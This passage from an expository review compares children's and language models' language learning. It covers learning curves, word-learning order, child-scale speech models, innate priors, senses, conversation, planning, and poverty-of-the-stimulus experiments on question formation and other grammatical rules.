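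The estimate of κ also depends on counting experience from birth. Infants may be unable to learn words from speech in their first months. If useful experience starts to accumulate at eight months, a child's experience doubles between 16 and 24 months, whereas the formula counts an increase of only half. A κ of 11 for that period would then fall to about 6.4, which is still well above 1.

Children's learning curves are much steeper than those of a pure accumulator with a gradual transition, and maturation or a late start probably doesn't explain all of the difference. It is not known whether children's curves are steeper than a language model's on a comparable measure.

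### Which words come first

Frank's exponents describe how fast a word is learned. In an older study, from 2022, Chang and Bergen compared the order in which children and language models learn words. They trained GPT-2, BERT and two LSTMs on 852 million tokens of books and Wikipedia. LSTMs are an earlier design that reads text one token at a time; one of the two read forwards only, and the other read in both directions. Chang and Bergen counted a word as learned by a network when its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value, and by children at the age when half of them say it.

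| Property of the word | Children | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier (explains 1% of the variation) | Earlier (explains 91–94%) |
| More concrete | Earlier | No effect |
| Longer | Later | Earlier |
| Found in longer sentences | Later | Later in three of the four |
| Noun | Before verbs and adjectives | After them in GPT-2 and the forward LSTM |

Together, these properties explained 92 to 95 per cent of the variation in when the networks learned a word, but only 43 per cent for children. Frequency predicts children's learning poorly, partly because function words are very common in speech but children say them late. The networks had no information about spelling, so word length itself cannot have affected them. Chang and Bergen suggest that short words tend to have more meanings, which makes them harder to predict.

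Concreteness is the most informative row. Children tend to learn concrete words like "ball" before abstract ones like "think", but the networks didn't. If children did so only because concrete words turn up in easier sentences, the networks should have learned those words earlier too. Children's preference for concrete words therefore probably comes from seeing and handling the things the words refer to, or from the way their concepts develop.

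Some of the other differences may reflect the training text. Its sentences averaged 15 tokens, compared with 4.5 in CHILDES, and the frequencies of the checklist words in the two sources correlated at only 0.78. The networks were also trained on about 45 times as much language as Chang and Bergen estimated a child hears in four years.

Comparisons with the brain have found a closer resemblance. Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues traced how the brain's responses to language mature, and reported that language models, as they train, acquire representations that could be found only in adult brains. This is compatible with everything in the table, because two learners can pass through similar stages while needing very different amounts of language and learning words in a different order.

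### The errors that children make

For a time, children learning English say things like "I goed" and "two foots". They have rarely heard anyone say these, so the errors are evidence about the rules they are forming. A good model of how children learn language ought to make similar errors before it learns the adult forms.

*Architecture- and data-constrained LLMs don't produce childlike language* reports experiments that limited GPT-2's training data and reduced its number of layers, its number of attention heads (the parts that let one position in a text draw on others), the length of the list of numbers representing each token, the amount of preceding text it could use, and the number of training steps. None of the restricted versions produced language with the patterns found in children's speech, and the study concludes that current language models are poor theories of how people acquire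 language.

That conclusion is broader than the experiment. Making a network smaller or stopping its training early is a crude imitation of a two-year-old, who also has to plan a sentence, pronounce it and use it to get what they want. Training a network to continue text doesn't push it to simplify. The result does show that limiting a model's capacity or training isn't enough to produce childlike errors, though it was reasonable to think it might be.

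### Models trained on one child's days in order

All the models so far learned from text, mostly in an order unrelated to a child's life. A group at Princeton University has tried to imitate childhood much more closely. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes the group's recordings, made for 12 to 14 hours a day in 15 American homes with 17 infants, over a median of 944 days. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of eight of these children on the speech around that child, which came to between 6 and 27 million words.

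Each model learns from sound and begins with random parameters. An encoder sorts speech into 512 kinds of sound unit, each lasting 20 milliseconds, and a decoder learns to predict the next unit. The model trains on the speech day by day, in the order the family produced it. After each day, it trains again on speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely to be chosen, a process called "replay". A word counts as learned when the model has confidently predicted its sounds, almost from start to finish, on at least 15 occasions in speech it had not yet trained on.

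The models developed units that matched 36 to 38 of the 39 English speech sounds in the analysis. Their vocabulary growth also followed the children's closely. Raviv and colleagues compared the ages at which each child and its model reached 10, 20 and so on up to 90 per cent of a 649-word checklist, and found an average difference of 22 days.

Raviv and colleagues used each child's vocabulary record to set up that child's model, so the apparent similarity in how the models and the children gain from experience is not direct evidence against Frank. The age at which the child understood 50 words determined how often the model updated its parameters, and the age at which the child knew half the checklist determined when the decoder's learning rate rose. They then chose the amount of replay that gave the best match. Because two points on the curve were already used as settings, the error of 22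 days shows how closely the models were fitted to the children rather than how well they predict them. The steepness of the curves, which is closest to what κ measures, matched only partly, because the models started late and then learned faster than the children.

The vocabulary records are also incomplete. Parents reported which words their children understood only up to 16 months, so later values on the curves are extrapolations. For three of the children, the end of the model's curve is an extrapolation too. The speech was also simplified, because a synthesiser read out the transcripts in a few clear female voices, without the background noise, overlapping talk or original intonation. And the model learns only how a word sounds and where it tends to occur, which is less than parents mean when they report that a child understands it.

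The model for one child, whom the researchers call Coral, needed many replays of each day's quantity of speech. It learned few words with one to five exposures and needed 25 to 30. At 25 exposures, an eight-hour day of speech is followed by 24 rounds of replay, or 192 hours at normal speed. Brains reactivate recent experience during sleep, but a child could not go over the day that many times in a night. Replay works much like the repeated epochs that help other models when text is scarce.

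Raviv and colleagues also varied how much of Coral's daily speech the model received. By 24 months of simulated age, a model given 10 per cent of the speech had learned none of the 649 words, and one given 30 per cent had learned 80. A model given 70 per cent learned about nine-tenths as many words as one given all of it. Between 30 and 70 per cent, the amount of speech rose 2.3-fold and the odds of knowing a checklist word rose roughly fiftyfold, which corresponds to a κ of between 4 and 5. That is far above the 1 that Frank found for GPT-2, and it comes from a neural network scored, as children are, by a yes-or-no criterion. The rise in the decoder's learning rate may account for part of this high κ. The timing of that rise depends on the number of parameter updates, and a model given less speech makes fewer updates, so it may reach the faster stage late or not at all.

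## What explains children's efficiency?

Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the language that goes into a large model, and word counts alone cannot explain how they do it. In his 2023 paper, Frank offered three explanations: evolution prepared the human mind for learning, the senses connect words to the world, and much of the language children hear comes in conversations they take part in. He regarded the three as compatible. Other researchers point out that people bring years of earlier learning to each new task, that children become better learners as they grow, and that people can learn by imagining the results of an action. Each explanation has some support, but nobody has measured how much of the data gap any of them accounts for. (Brain size, another common suggestion, is worth about a factor of ten in most comparisons.)

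### What evolution could have supplied

Babies seem to have expectations about the physical world very early. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which two-month-olds expected an object to move as a single connected whole. Some psychologists think babies start life with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, while others think they start with constraints on learning that make such knowledge develop quickly. Either would act as a strong prior. A child who already sees a cup as one thing, separate from the table, has far fewer possible meanings to consider on hearing "cup".

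The size of the genome limits how much knowledge could be inborn. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each has four possible values, so it carries 2 bits:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits ≈ 0.75 gigabytes

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the size of the human genome as 3 gigabytes, which assumes a full byte per base pair. Two bits per base pair are enough, which reduces the total to about 750 megabytes. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins, and little of the whole genome is specific to the brain. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up about 10 terabytes at two bytes each, some 13,000 times as much as the genome. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, so the entire genome contains one bit for every 17,000 of them.

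Evolution therefore can't have stored anything like a pretrained model in our DNA. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the equivalent of training the parameters still happens within a lifetime. Such inborn help can be very compact and still greatly reduce the data a learner needs. For example, many image-recognition networks have a built-in rule that a pattern is the same wherever it appears in the picture. The rule takes a few lines of code, and with it the network doesn't have to learn every pattern again at every position.

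Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, tested how much a compact mechanism could achieve in vision. They trained a network on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, equivalent to about three months of waking life. In each training example, the network receives one complete frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and must fill in the rest of the second frame. The first frame already shows what the scene looks like, so the visible patches of the second mostly add information about movement.

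Short programs then extract what the network has learned. To find the outline of a cup, a program shifts one small patch of it and checks which other parts of the picture the network predicts will move too. With this method, the network was more than 90 per cent accurate at identifying which of two points was further away. It was also nearly perfect on most tests of what happens when a hand moves one or two objects. Training on 132 hours of video from a single child gave similar results on most tasks. Performance was much worse when Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames instead, so a small change in the learning task greatly affected what the network learned from the same video.

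Aw and colleagues propose that evolution supplies the network's design, its learning rule and the short programs, and that experience supplies all the content. What evolution supplies would fit easily into 0.75 gigabytes, and the proposal weakens the case for detailed inborn concepts of objects. But the researchers wrote the programs themselves, and they did not test object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. The network also learns no word meanings, so it is not yet evidence about language.

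Evolution may have supplied goals as well. A baby doesn't have to learn that pain is bad or that a surprising noise is interesting, and these innate reward functions affect what the child tries to do and therefore what it learns. Patel mentions the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who has argued that these reward functions were the more important product of evolution. The best evidence from machines concerns curiosity. Dubey and colleagues tested people and learning agents on a small game that gives a reward only at the end. A standard agent came nowhere near finishing it in 10 million steps. An agent with an extra reward for surprising situations finished in about 4 million, which is still more than a thousand times the roughly 3,000 steps that people needed.

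Patel raises another objection to evolutionary explanations. If pretraining on trillions of tokens only makes up for what a child inherits, a pretrained model should learn new skills from as few examples as an educated person does. Yet developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill.

To test a proposed inborn ingredient, researchers could add it to a model trained on a child-scale amount of text and measure how much more text the same model needs to perform as well without it. An ingredient that only provides a better starting point should lose its advantage as the amount of text increases, as happened with the cellular automata, while one that improves the learning rule should keep it.

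### Sixteen years before the first driving lesson

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, after 16 years of learning how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and what road signs mean. Patel argues that even if all of this counts as training data, it is three or four orders of magnitude less than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

A rough calculation supports him. Sixteen years at 14 waking hours a day is about 80,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software on, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 4,000 times as many. The comparison is loose, because not every mile becomes training data, and because the network that steers the car has to be small enough to run on the car's computer. Developers can make up for its lack of parameters with extra data, as they can with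 small language models.

Dubey and colleagues measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a computer game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and opens a door. They told players only which keyboard keys to use. They then disguised familiar features while keeping the shortest route and the reward the same, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

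| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textured background that hides platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured background, and no two platforms alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
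| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of the visual cues about objects masked | 20 | 40 |

Masking all the cues made the game take eleven times as long. Players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the layout. The true effect is probably larger, because the game had a 30-minute limit and many people gave up.

Dubey and colleagues ran the curious agent on similar versions of the small game to test whether the disguised versions were just harder to see. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. This was probably because its network had the built-in rule about patterns described earlier.

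Even so, familiar pictures explain only a small part of the difference between people and the agent. When Dubey and colleagues changed the textures of the small game, people needed 6,500 key presses instead of 3,000, while the agent still needed about 4 million, so the ratio fell from roughly 1,300 to 600. The remaining ratio doesn't measure pure learning ability either, because people playing the disguised game still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually moves the player left and that games have goals.

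The experiment also can't separate earlier learning from evolution. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, but the general idea of an object may be partly inborn. The cues that mattered most were those infants can use earliest, which fits either account. Prior knowledge isn't always useful, either. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, assuming she was the goal, and missed hidden rewards. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

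Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues that no known learning algorithm could learn to drive from 20 or 30 hours of lessons, as a teenager does, even with the same life experience. He accepts that comparing those hours alone with a car company's whole dataset is unfair. But if an algorithm could match the teenager, he reasons, a company would let it spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then give it 30 hours in a car. This would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done, so he infers that nobody knows how to do it.

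His inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A network that had learned from such varied experience might be far too large for a car, and training it might cost more than collecting driving miles. In-context learning also shows that earlier training can make later learning fast. The direct test would give a general-purpose agent about 80,000 hours of varied video and simulated activity, with no size limit, followed by 20 hours of driving. If it drove as well as a new driver, earlier learning would be enough to explain the difference.

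### Sight, hearing and touch

A child who hears "ball" may also see the ball, feel it and watch it roll away. These signals arrive together, so each one helps the child interpret the others. A language model trained only on text has to learn what balls are like from the words around "ball". Frank suggests that rich sensory experience lets children form and revise theories about the world, and then attach words to things they already understand.

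Evidence from blind people counts against the simplest version of this idea, that children need fewer words because they take in so much other data. Byrnes estimates, without checking closely, that vision provides more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain. If the quantity of data explained human sample efficiency, losing nearly all of it should severely impair general intelligence. But people who are blind from birth are as capable as sighted people, except at tasks that need sight. Byrnes says the same of deafblind people.

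Patel makes a similar argument about deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading. He claims that they take in far fewer than 200 million words by adulthood and still develop full general intelligence. He cites no study or count. A child who grows up among fluent signers receives a complete language by sight, so the total could be much closer to a hearing child's than he supposes.

The strongest evidence comes from deafblind people, and it rules out the quantity of sensory data as the main explanation for children's efficiency. It leaves open whether a learner needs some direct contact with the things that words describe. Many deafblind people could see or hear for a time, as Helen Keller could until she was 19 months old, and a deafblind child can still hold a cup while someone spells its name into the other hand. A small amount of contact, through any of the senses, might be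 enough.

Child-scale models have gained nothing from captioned pictures so far, but blind children could provide a better test of whether sight helps explain children's efficiency. If sight greatly reduces the amount of language a child needs to hear, blind children should need to hear many more words than sighted children to reach the same vocabulary. Researchers could record blind and sighted children at home and compare how many words each child has heard by the time they can say, for example, 300. They would also need to match the kinds of words the children have learned, since a blind child has less reason to learn colour terms early.

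### Conversation and curiosity

Children also influence what they hear. A baby who points at a dog is likely to hear the word "dog" a moment later, while looking at it. *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of activity in a constructivist framework, in which children gradually build their language out of experience. The framework's main terms are a language-ready brain, a multimodal environment, active learning and dynamic development. Dynamic development means that a child's abilities change what it can learn from. For example, a baby who starts to crawl can reach new objects, and adults talk about them.

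*Brains over Bots* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' announcement of the framework, says the central claim is about how children learn rather than how much information they receive. It also states that a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. That figure is just the data gap expressed in years, and the framework doesn't predict how many words each component should save.

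In principle, a learner who chooses their own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a learner must find a cut-off somewhere among 1,000 positions, and each example reveals only whether one position is above or below the cut-off. A learner who always picks the middle of the remaining range needs about 10 examples, while one who receives examples at random needs on the order of a thousand.

Babies do seem to choose well. In *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2025), the psychologist Laura Schulz says that from the start they select what to look at, for how long and when to look away. The article also describes a study in which 144 babies watched animated animals, mostly repeated but occasionally new. They looked longer at new animals and less at familiar ones, as a mathematical model of rational exploration predicted. But where a baby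 looks has little effect on which sentences adults say, so choosing probably reduces the data needed for language much less than in the example of the cut-off.

Xu, Ralston and colleagues, in *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), tested the effect of conversation directly. They trained a very small GPT-2, with 2.9 million parameters, on about 725,000 words that parents had said to infants. The model then held 25-turn conversations with Google's Gemini, which played the parent and rated how easy each reply was to understand, from 0 to 100. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more likely.

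The small model became easier to understand, and its replies became more like those of real children, but its syntax and knowledge of word meaning did not consistently improve. Xu, Ralston and colleagues concluded that interaction may matter more for using language appropriately than for learning its structure. However, Gemini's ratings were both the reward and the measure of success, and they correlated only moderately (0.57) with GPT-4's ratings. BabyLM's Interaction track had a similar outcome.

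One possible reason is that the feedback was too crude. A single intelligibility score is much less informative than a parent who says "you mean the *red* one?" and hands it over. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) argues that small models may need a more comprehensive signal, with feedback on larger matters than the next word. Frank cites chatbots as evidence that interaction helps, since developers use human feedback to make them respond sensibly in conversation. But that training comes after pretraining on a vast amount of text, so it can't show that interaction reduces the text needed.

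A fair experiment would use pairs of identical models. One model in each pair would talk with a conversation partner, and the other would train on the transcript. Because both receive the same words, any advantage for the first must come from its ability to ask, try things out and get replies that depend on what it said.

### Getting better at learning

If Frank is right that children's word learning accelerates, it could be because they get faster at processing speech or because what they already know helps them learn more. Memory also improves greatly during the first three years.

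Existing knowledge can greatly increase how much a child learns from the same speech. Suppose a child can work out the one new word in a five-word sentence only if the other four are familiar. If the child knows each of those four with a probability of 50 per cent, about 6 per cent of such sentences are usable (0.5⁴). At 90 per cent, about 66 per cent are usable, or about ten times as many. Children can also draw on grammar and on what the speaker probably intends, so Frank expects them to extract more from each sentence as they grow.

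He doubts that adults cause the acceleration by adjusting the difficulty of their speech. Parents don't usually fit their language closely to a child's level, and training language models on simpler text first hasn't helped them. Broader changes in the richness of conversation could still contribute.

The acceleration is still in doubt, and no experiment has yet shown that changing a child's processing speed or prior knowledge changes the learning rate. The explanation is also incomplete. If learning to learn is so valuable, a language model that already knows many words should benefit too, but the GPT-2 models trained on child-directed speech showed no acceleration. Something must allow children to start the process with far less language. Frank mentions meta-learning, or training on many small learning tasks, as a possible way for models to acquire the ability.

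Children adopted from abroad could help separate the causes. A five-year-old adopted into a new language has mature hearing and memory but knows none of its words. If maturation causes most of the acceleration, the child should learn quickly from the first weeks. If knowledge of the language itself matters more, the child should start slowly and then speed up, as toddlers do. The corresponding test for models would be to train a small GPT-2 to learn invented words from a few examples, then train it on child-directed speech and see whether κ rises above 1.

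### Planning inside a learned model

People can also learn from things that haven't happened. A chess player considers a move, imagines the reply and rejects the move without losing a piece. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent does something similar by learning a model of its surroundings and trying out actions inside it. This approach has produced the most striking sample efficiency of any current AI method.

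*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with four parts. One network compresses the screen into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how an action will change that list and whether it will earn a reward. A third proposes actions, and the fourth estimates how much reward lies ahead. Before each move, the agent tries a few actions in its learned model, drops the weaker ones and looks further ahead with the rest. It then trains itself to prefer the action that came out best. It also uses its current model to re-estimate how good past situations were, so it can learn from the same real move several times.

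The usual test consists of 26 Atari video games, with 100,000 actions in each, or about two hours of play. Researchers score agents by

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human score − random player's score)

so 0 means random play and 1 means human level. EfficientZero V2 has a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. For comparison, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* gives figures for DQN, an older agent that learns no model of the game. With *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) as the source, DQN's mean is 2.20 and its median 0.96, after 500 times as much play.

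The scores behind these averages vary enormously between games. EfficientZero V2 beats the human score in 15 of the 26 games. In Asterix it scores about 62,000 to the human's 8,503, or 7.5 on the scale above. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it scores about 100 to the human's 69,571, or 0.001. The human figures come from professional players, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), so an ordinary beginner would do worse. Other agents of this type are less consistent. Of the six compared in *DyMoDreamer* (2025), the agent with the highest mean, 1.57, has a median of only 0.71.

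The failures fit the results on prior knowledge. In Freeway, the player earns nothing until a chicken has crossed the whole road, and an agent that starts with random moves will almost never get it across within the allowed play. Four of the six agents score zero. A person sees a chicken and a road and knows at once what to try. Planning helps an agent use rewards it has already found, but it helps much less with finding the first one.

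Byrnes argues that simulated games should count as well as real ones. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing itself, needed tens of millions of games. If all but a hundred of those had taken place inside a learned model, he would still consider the total important to how it learns. People can't simulate games on that scale, because replaying a game in their heads takes up most of their attention. Much faster unconscious simulation would avoid this limit, but Byrnes finds it implausible. He thinks the brain does use some form of model-based learning, but one that nobody has yet discovered.

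It is also unclear how much planning could help with language, because a toddler listening to a conversation isn't choosing moves to win a reward. Imagined conversations can contain only what the child already knows, but they might still help, since training on generated text helped models get more out of a fixed corpus.

Learning from observation is a clearer case. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in 2025, learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft entirely from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions even when only 100 of those hours included the keyboard and mouse actions. Similarly, a teenager learning to drive has already watched other people drive for years.

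Dubey's fully masked game would be a good test of how much planning matters. People playing it cannot use most of their visual knowledge, and they take about 20 minutes to finish. If planning accounts for most of their remaining advantage, an agent like EfficientZero V2 with an added reward for curiosity should need a similar amount of play. If it needs thousands of times more, people must have some other advantage.

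### What computation could replace

Most of these explanations are compatible, and several depend on each other. An inborn interest in new things leads a baby to explore, and what the baby learns that way later helps them learn to drive quickly. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate how much each explanation reduces the data needed and multiply the results. Only the stronger versions conflict with the evidence or with each other. For example, if babies inherit detailed concepts of objects, early experience explains less.

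Planning and replay give the clearest reason to expect more computation to narrow the gap, because they use extra processing to learn more from the same experience. Brain size is another reason, though according to the scaling laws its effect would be small. If children learn efficiently because of what they have already learned, broader pretraining should make new skills easier for models to learn. But this takes more data as well as more computation, and Byrnes doubts that current algorithms would benefit as a child does.

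The compute needed to give a model evolved priors depends on how engineers obtain them. Copying a known learning rule or reward could take almost none. Rediscovering one by automated search could take an enormous amount, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years and each trial lasted a lifetime. Learning to learn is similar, because meta-learning replaces some of that search with extra training.

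If children learn efficiently because of their contact with the world or with other people, more computation alone would do little to make models as efficient. A developer can simulate a parent, as Xu, Ralston and colleagues did with Gemini, but a small model taught this way would need less text only because Gemini had already been trained on trillions of words.

Researchers have tried repeating the data, strong weight decay and ensembles on datasets the size of a child's language input, where training takes little compute. They have not tested planning on language to a comparable extent.

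## When is a language model evidence about how children learn?

Children seem to bring something to language that current models lack, and linguists have argued since the 1960s about whether it includes knowledge of grammar. A language model with no built-in grammar can show that children might not need any either, but only if its training text gives it no more help than a child gets from listening. Models trained on trillions of words fail that condition. Models trained on about as much language as a child hears have partly met it for some grammatical rules, though not for the most famous one. The evidence on whether these models learn the way children do is much weaker.

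### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

The best-known example is the rule for forming yes/no questions, which child-scale models fail to learn. "Can the boy swim?" could come from moving either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause to the front. The two rules produce different questions only for sentences like "The boy who is smiling can swim". *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reports that sentences that would show which rule is correct make up less than 0.1 per cent of speech to children. Yet children between three and five mostly follow the main-clause rule.

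The linguist Noam Chomsky built an argument for innate grammar on cases like this in 1965. It runs roughly as follows:

1. What a child hears is compatible with several different rules.
2. Children nevertheless settle reliably on the same one.
3. No learner without constraints specific to language could do this from what a child hears.
4. Children must therefore be born with such constraints.

Opponents usually reject the third step. They think general abilities, such as noticing which words occur together and working out what a speaker means, are enough to learn a language. Nobody can test this by raising a child without innate constraints, but a language model is a learner without them.

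Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, set out when a model counts as a counterexample. Their reasoning comes down to this:

1. The model has no built-in constraints specific to language.
2. It has no other relevant advantage over a child, either in its design or in its training data.
3. It learns the rule.
4. The rule can therefore be learned without those constraints.

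Chomsky's third step is a claim about every possible learner, so a single model that succeeds on a rule refutes the claim for that rule. A failure rules out only that model's design, since another might succeed. A success removes one reason for thinking that children have innate grammar, but it doesn't show that they lack it.

Models and children differ in many ways, and it matters whether each difference helps or hinders the model. A text-only model can't see what people are talking about or ask a question. This makes its successes more convincing, but its failures may be due to the missing help. An advantage makes success less convincing and failure more informative. For instance, models get text already divided into words, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, consider this advantage too small to matter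 for learning syntax.

Language models are trained on far more language than children hear. Frank's upper bound for a five-year-old is 60 million words, or about 12 million sentences at the five-word average of CHILDES. If 0.1 per cent of these distinguished the two rules for questions, the child would have heard at most 12,000 such sentences. At the same rate, a model trained on 11.5 trillion words, in sentences of 25 words, would get 460 million, so its success would not show whether 12,000 are enough.

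Wilcox and colleagues therefore require, at minimum, that the model see no more examples of the construction in question than a child typically hears. They add that web text probably includes linguistics textbooks containing the sentences that researchers use as tests. They object to the data, so a model trained on a child-scale amount of data could still be a valid counterexample even if it used an enormous amount of computation.

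### Taking a construction out of the training text

A child might work out a rule from related sentences, without hearing direct examples of it. Researchers can test this with controlled rearing, by removing every direct example from a model's training text. Misra and Mahowald (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* with phrases like "a lovely three weeks". These are odd in English because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and adjectives normally come after numbers.

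Misra and Mahowald found 2,448 such phrases in BabyLM's 100-million-word corpus, about one in every 4,700 utterances. They trained one set of transformers (the type of network behind GPT and BERT) on the full corpus and another on a version without the phrases, repeating other text to keep the length the same. They tested both sets on 2,027 new sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable, comparing each sentence with four damaged versions. For "a lovely three weeks", these would be "a three lovely weeks", "lovely three weeks", "a three weeks" and "a lovely weeks".

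The score for each phrase was

score = (1/n) × log(p_model / p_frequency)

where n is the length of the phrase, p_model is the probability the model gives it after the preceding words, and p_frequency is the probability one would expect from how common its words are. Dividing by p_frequency matters because removing sentences from a corpus changes how common some words are. A model was right only if the good phrase outscored all four damaged ones, so guessing would succeed one time in sixteen, or 6.25 per cent.

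The models trained on the full corpus were right about 70 per cent of the time, and those trained without any examples of the construction were right 47 per cent of the time. Simple models that predict each word from the previous one or three words scored zero, so familiar short sequences can't explain the result. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 83 per cent on a slightly different measure.

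A search through 100 million words can miss examples, and the model might have learned the construction from the few that remained. To test this, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the phrases with an invented word order, simulating a search that had missed that many. This made almost no difference. They also changed all the phrases to the order "three lovely a weeks". Models trained on that corpus were right about 37 per cent of the time on the invented pattern, which they had seen, and about 43 per cent on the real one, which they had not, so something in the rest of English evidently supports the real pattern.

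Misra and Mahowald also looked for it by removing other kinds of sentence. Without phrases that treat a plural measure as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time", the models assigned the unseen construction a 36.5 per cent lower probability on average. Removing phrases like "the lovely three weeks" had almost no effect, although they look more like the construction. Adjectives also follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, and the models did worse when the corpus was altered to make the two equally common.

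This is good evidence that a general-purpose learner can learn a rare construction from more common, related ones, but it is weaker evidence about children. The models were trained on as many words as a twelve-year-old might have heard, went through them up to 20 times, and were compared with adults' judgements. The construction also isn't one of the standard examples used to argue for innate grammar. Misra and Mahowald point out that the result is compatible with theories like Chomsky's in which rare structures derive from common ones.

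### Questions are harder

Question formation is a standard case, and the models failed at it. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs and transformers on 8.5 million words from a 9.6-million-word CHILDES dataset that excluded the children's own speech. By the estimates they used, that is near the low end of what an American three-year-old has heard. The networks learned the text well, with a perplexity of about 20 on new sentences, compared with 24 for a 5-gram model.

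For each statement, the researchers offered six possible questions, made by moving either auxiliary to the front and then deleting the first auxiliary, the main one or neither. With the boy who is smiling, four of the six would be:

- "Can the boy who is smiling swim?" (correct)
- "Can the boy who is smiling can swim?" (right auxiliary, but repeated)
- "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" (the first-auxiliary rule)
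- "Is the boy who is smiling swim?" (a mixture of the two rules)

The networks most often preferred the mixture, and the correct form was their second-rarest choice. Even if the repeated form counts as following the structure of the sentence, LSTMs chose a structural form 26 per cent of the time and transformers 27 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from choosing at random. Young children also make many mistakes with these questions, but usually ones that fit the main-clause rule, such as repeating the auxiliary.

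In a second experiment, Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions from speech to children. The networks almost always began an ordinary question with the right word. When the two rules gave different questions, the networks followed the first-auxiliary rule more often than the main-clause rule. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they tended to move the same word wherever it stood, a rule few linguists had considered. Training them to predict the whole corpus beforehand helped the LSTMs slightly but made the transformers worse.

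Yedetore and colleagues concluded that capturing the statistics of child-directed speech isn't enough to make a learner generalise as children do. The learner might also need a built-in preference for sentence structure, or a different general-purpose learner might succeed without one. They lean towards the first explanation because LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners of text available, and would probably have generalised correctly if the text contained clear evidence for doing so. The networks' failure is therefore stronger evidence than a model's failure usually is. But the networks were trained only on transcripts, so the missing evidence might be in intonation, in meaning or in what the speaker was doing.

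### Four rules, with the direct evidence removed

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, who built PoSH-BENCH, brought the two approaches together. They built corpora of speech and simple writing at several sizes, removed the direct evidence for four standard cases, and trained GPT-2 models on the rest. Besides question formation, they tested:

- **Islands**, clauses that a question word can't come out of. "You left after Tom broke the vase" doesn't allow "What did you leave after Tom broke?"
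- **Binding**, the rule that in "The girl said the boy hurt himself", the last word has to refer to the boy.
- **"Wanna"**, which can't replace "want to" in "Who do you want to sing?" if the question is about who should do the singing.

The table gives the percentage of minimal pairs in which the models preferred the grammatical sentence. Guessing would score 50%. The last column shows results for the original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text.

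| Rule | 10 million words, direct evidence removed | 50 million words, direct evidence removed | 100 million words, nothing removed | 40 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68 | 72 | 82 | 95 |
| Question formation | 56 | 54 | 52 | 79 |
| Binding | 53 | 65 | 73 | 78 |
| "Wanna" | 78 | 85 | 92 | 44 |

The results on islands and "wanna" come closest to a counterexample. The models scored well above chance after training on no direct examples and no more words than a five-year-old hears. But a score of 72 per cent shows only a tendency, and the argument concerns rules that children learn reliably. Results also depend on the test. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues cite a 2025 study with stricter scoring, in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two kinds of island.

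Question formation improved only with far more text, but more text doesn't always help. The original GPT-2 scored below chance on "wanna", probably because the word is rare in writing.

Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference, so these models seem to get most of what they know about the four rules from other sentences. The premise that direct examples are too rare may be true but matter less than it appears to.

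Yang, Bisazza and colleagues tested whether built-in grammar would fix the failures by trying three additions to models trained on 10 million words. One model first trained on sequences of nested brackets, which are structured like clauses inside clauses. Another used the grammatical structure of each sentence to guide its attention. A third gave more weight to recent words at first and gradually relaxed this limit, to imitate a child's growing memory. These additions improved general grammar scores but did not consistently help with the four rules. They are only three of many possible additions, but the results make it harder to read a plain network's failure as support for innate grammar.

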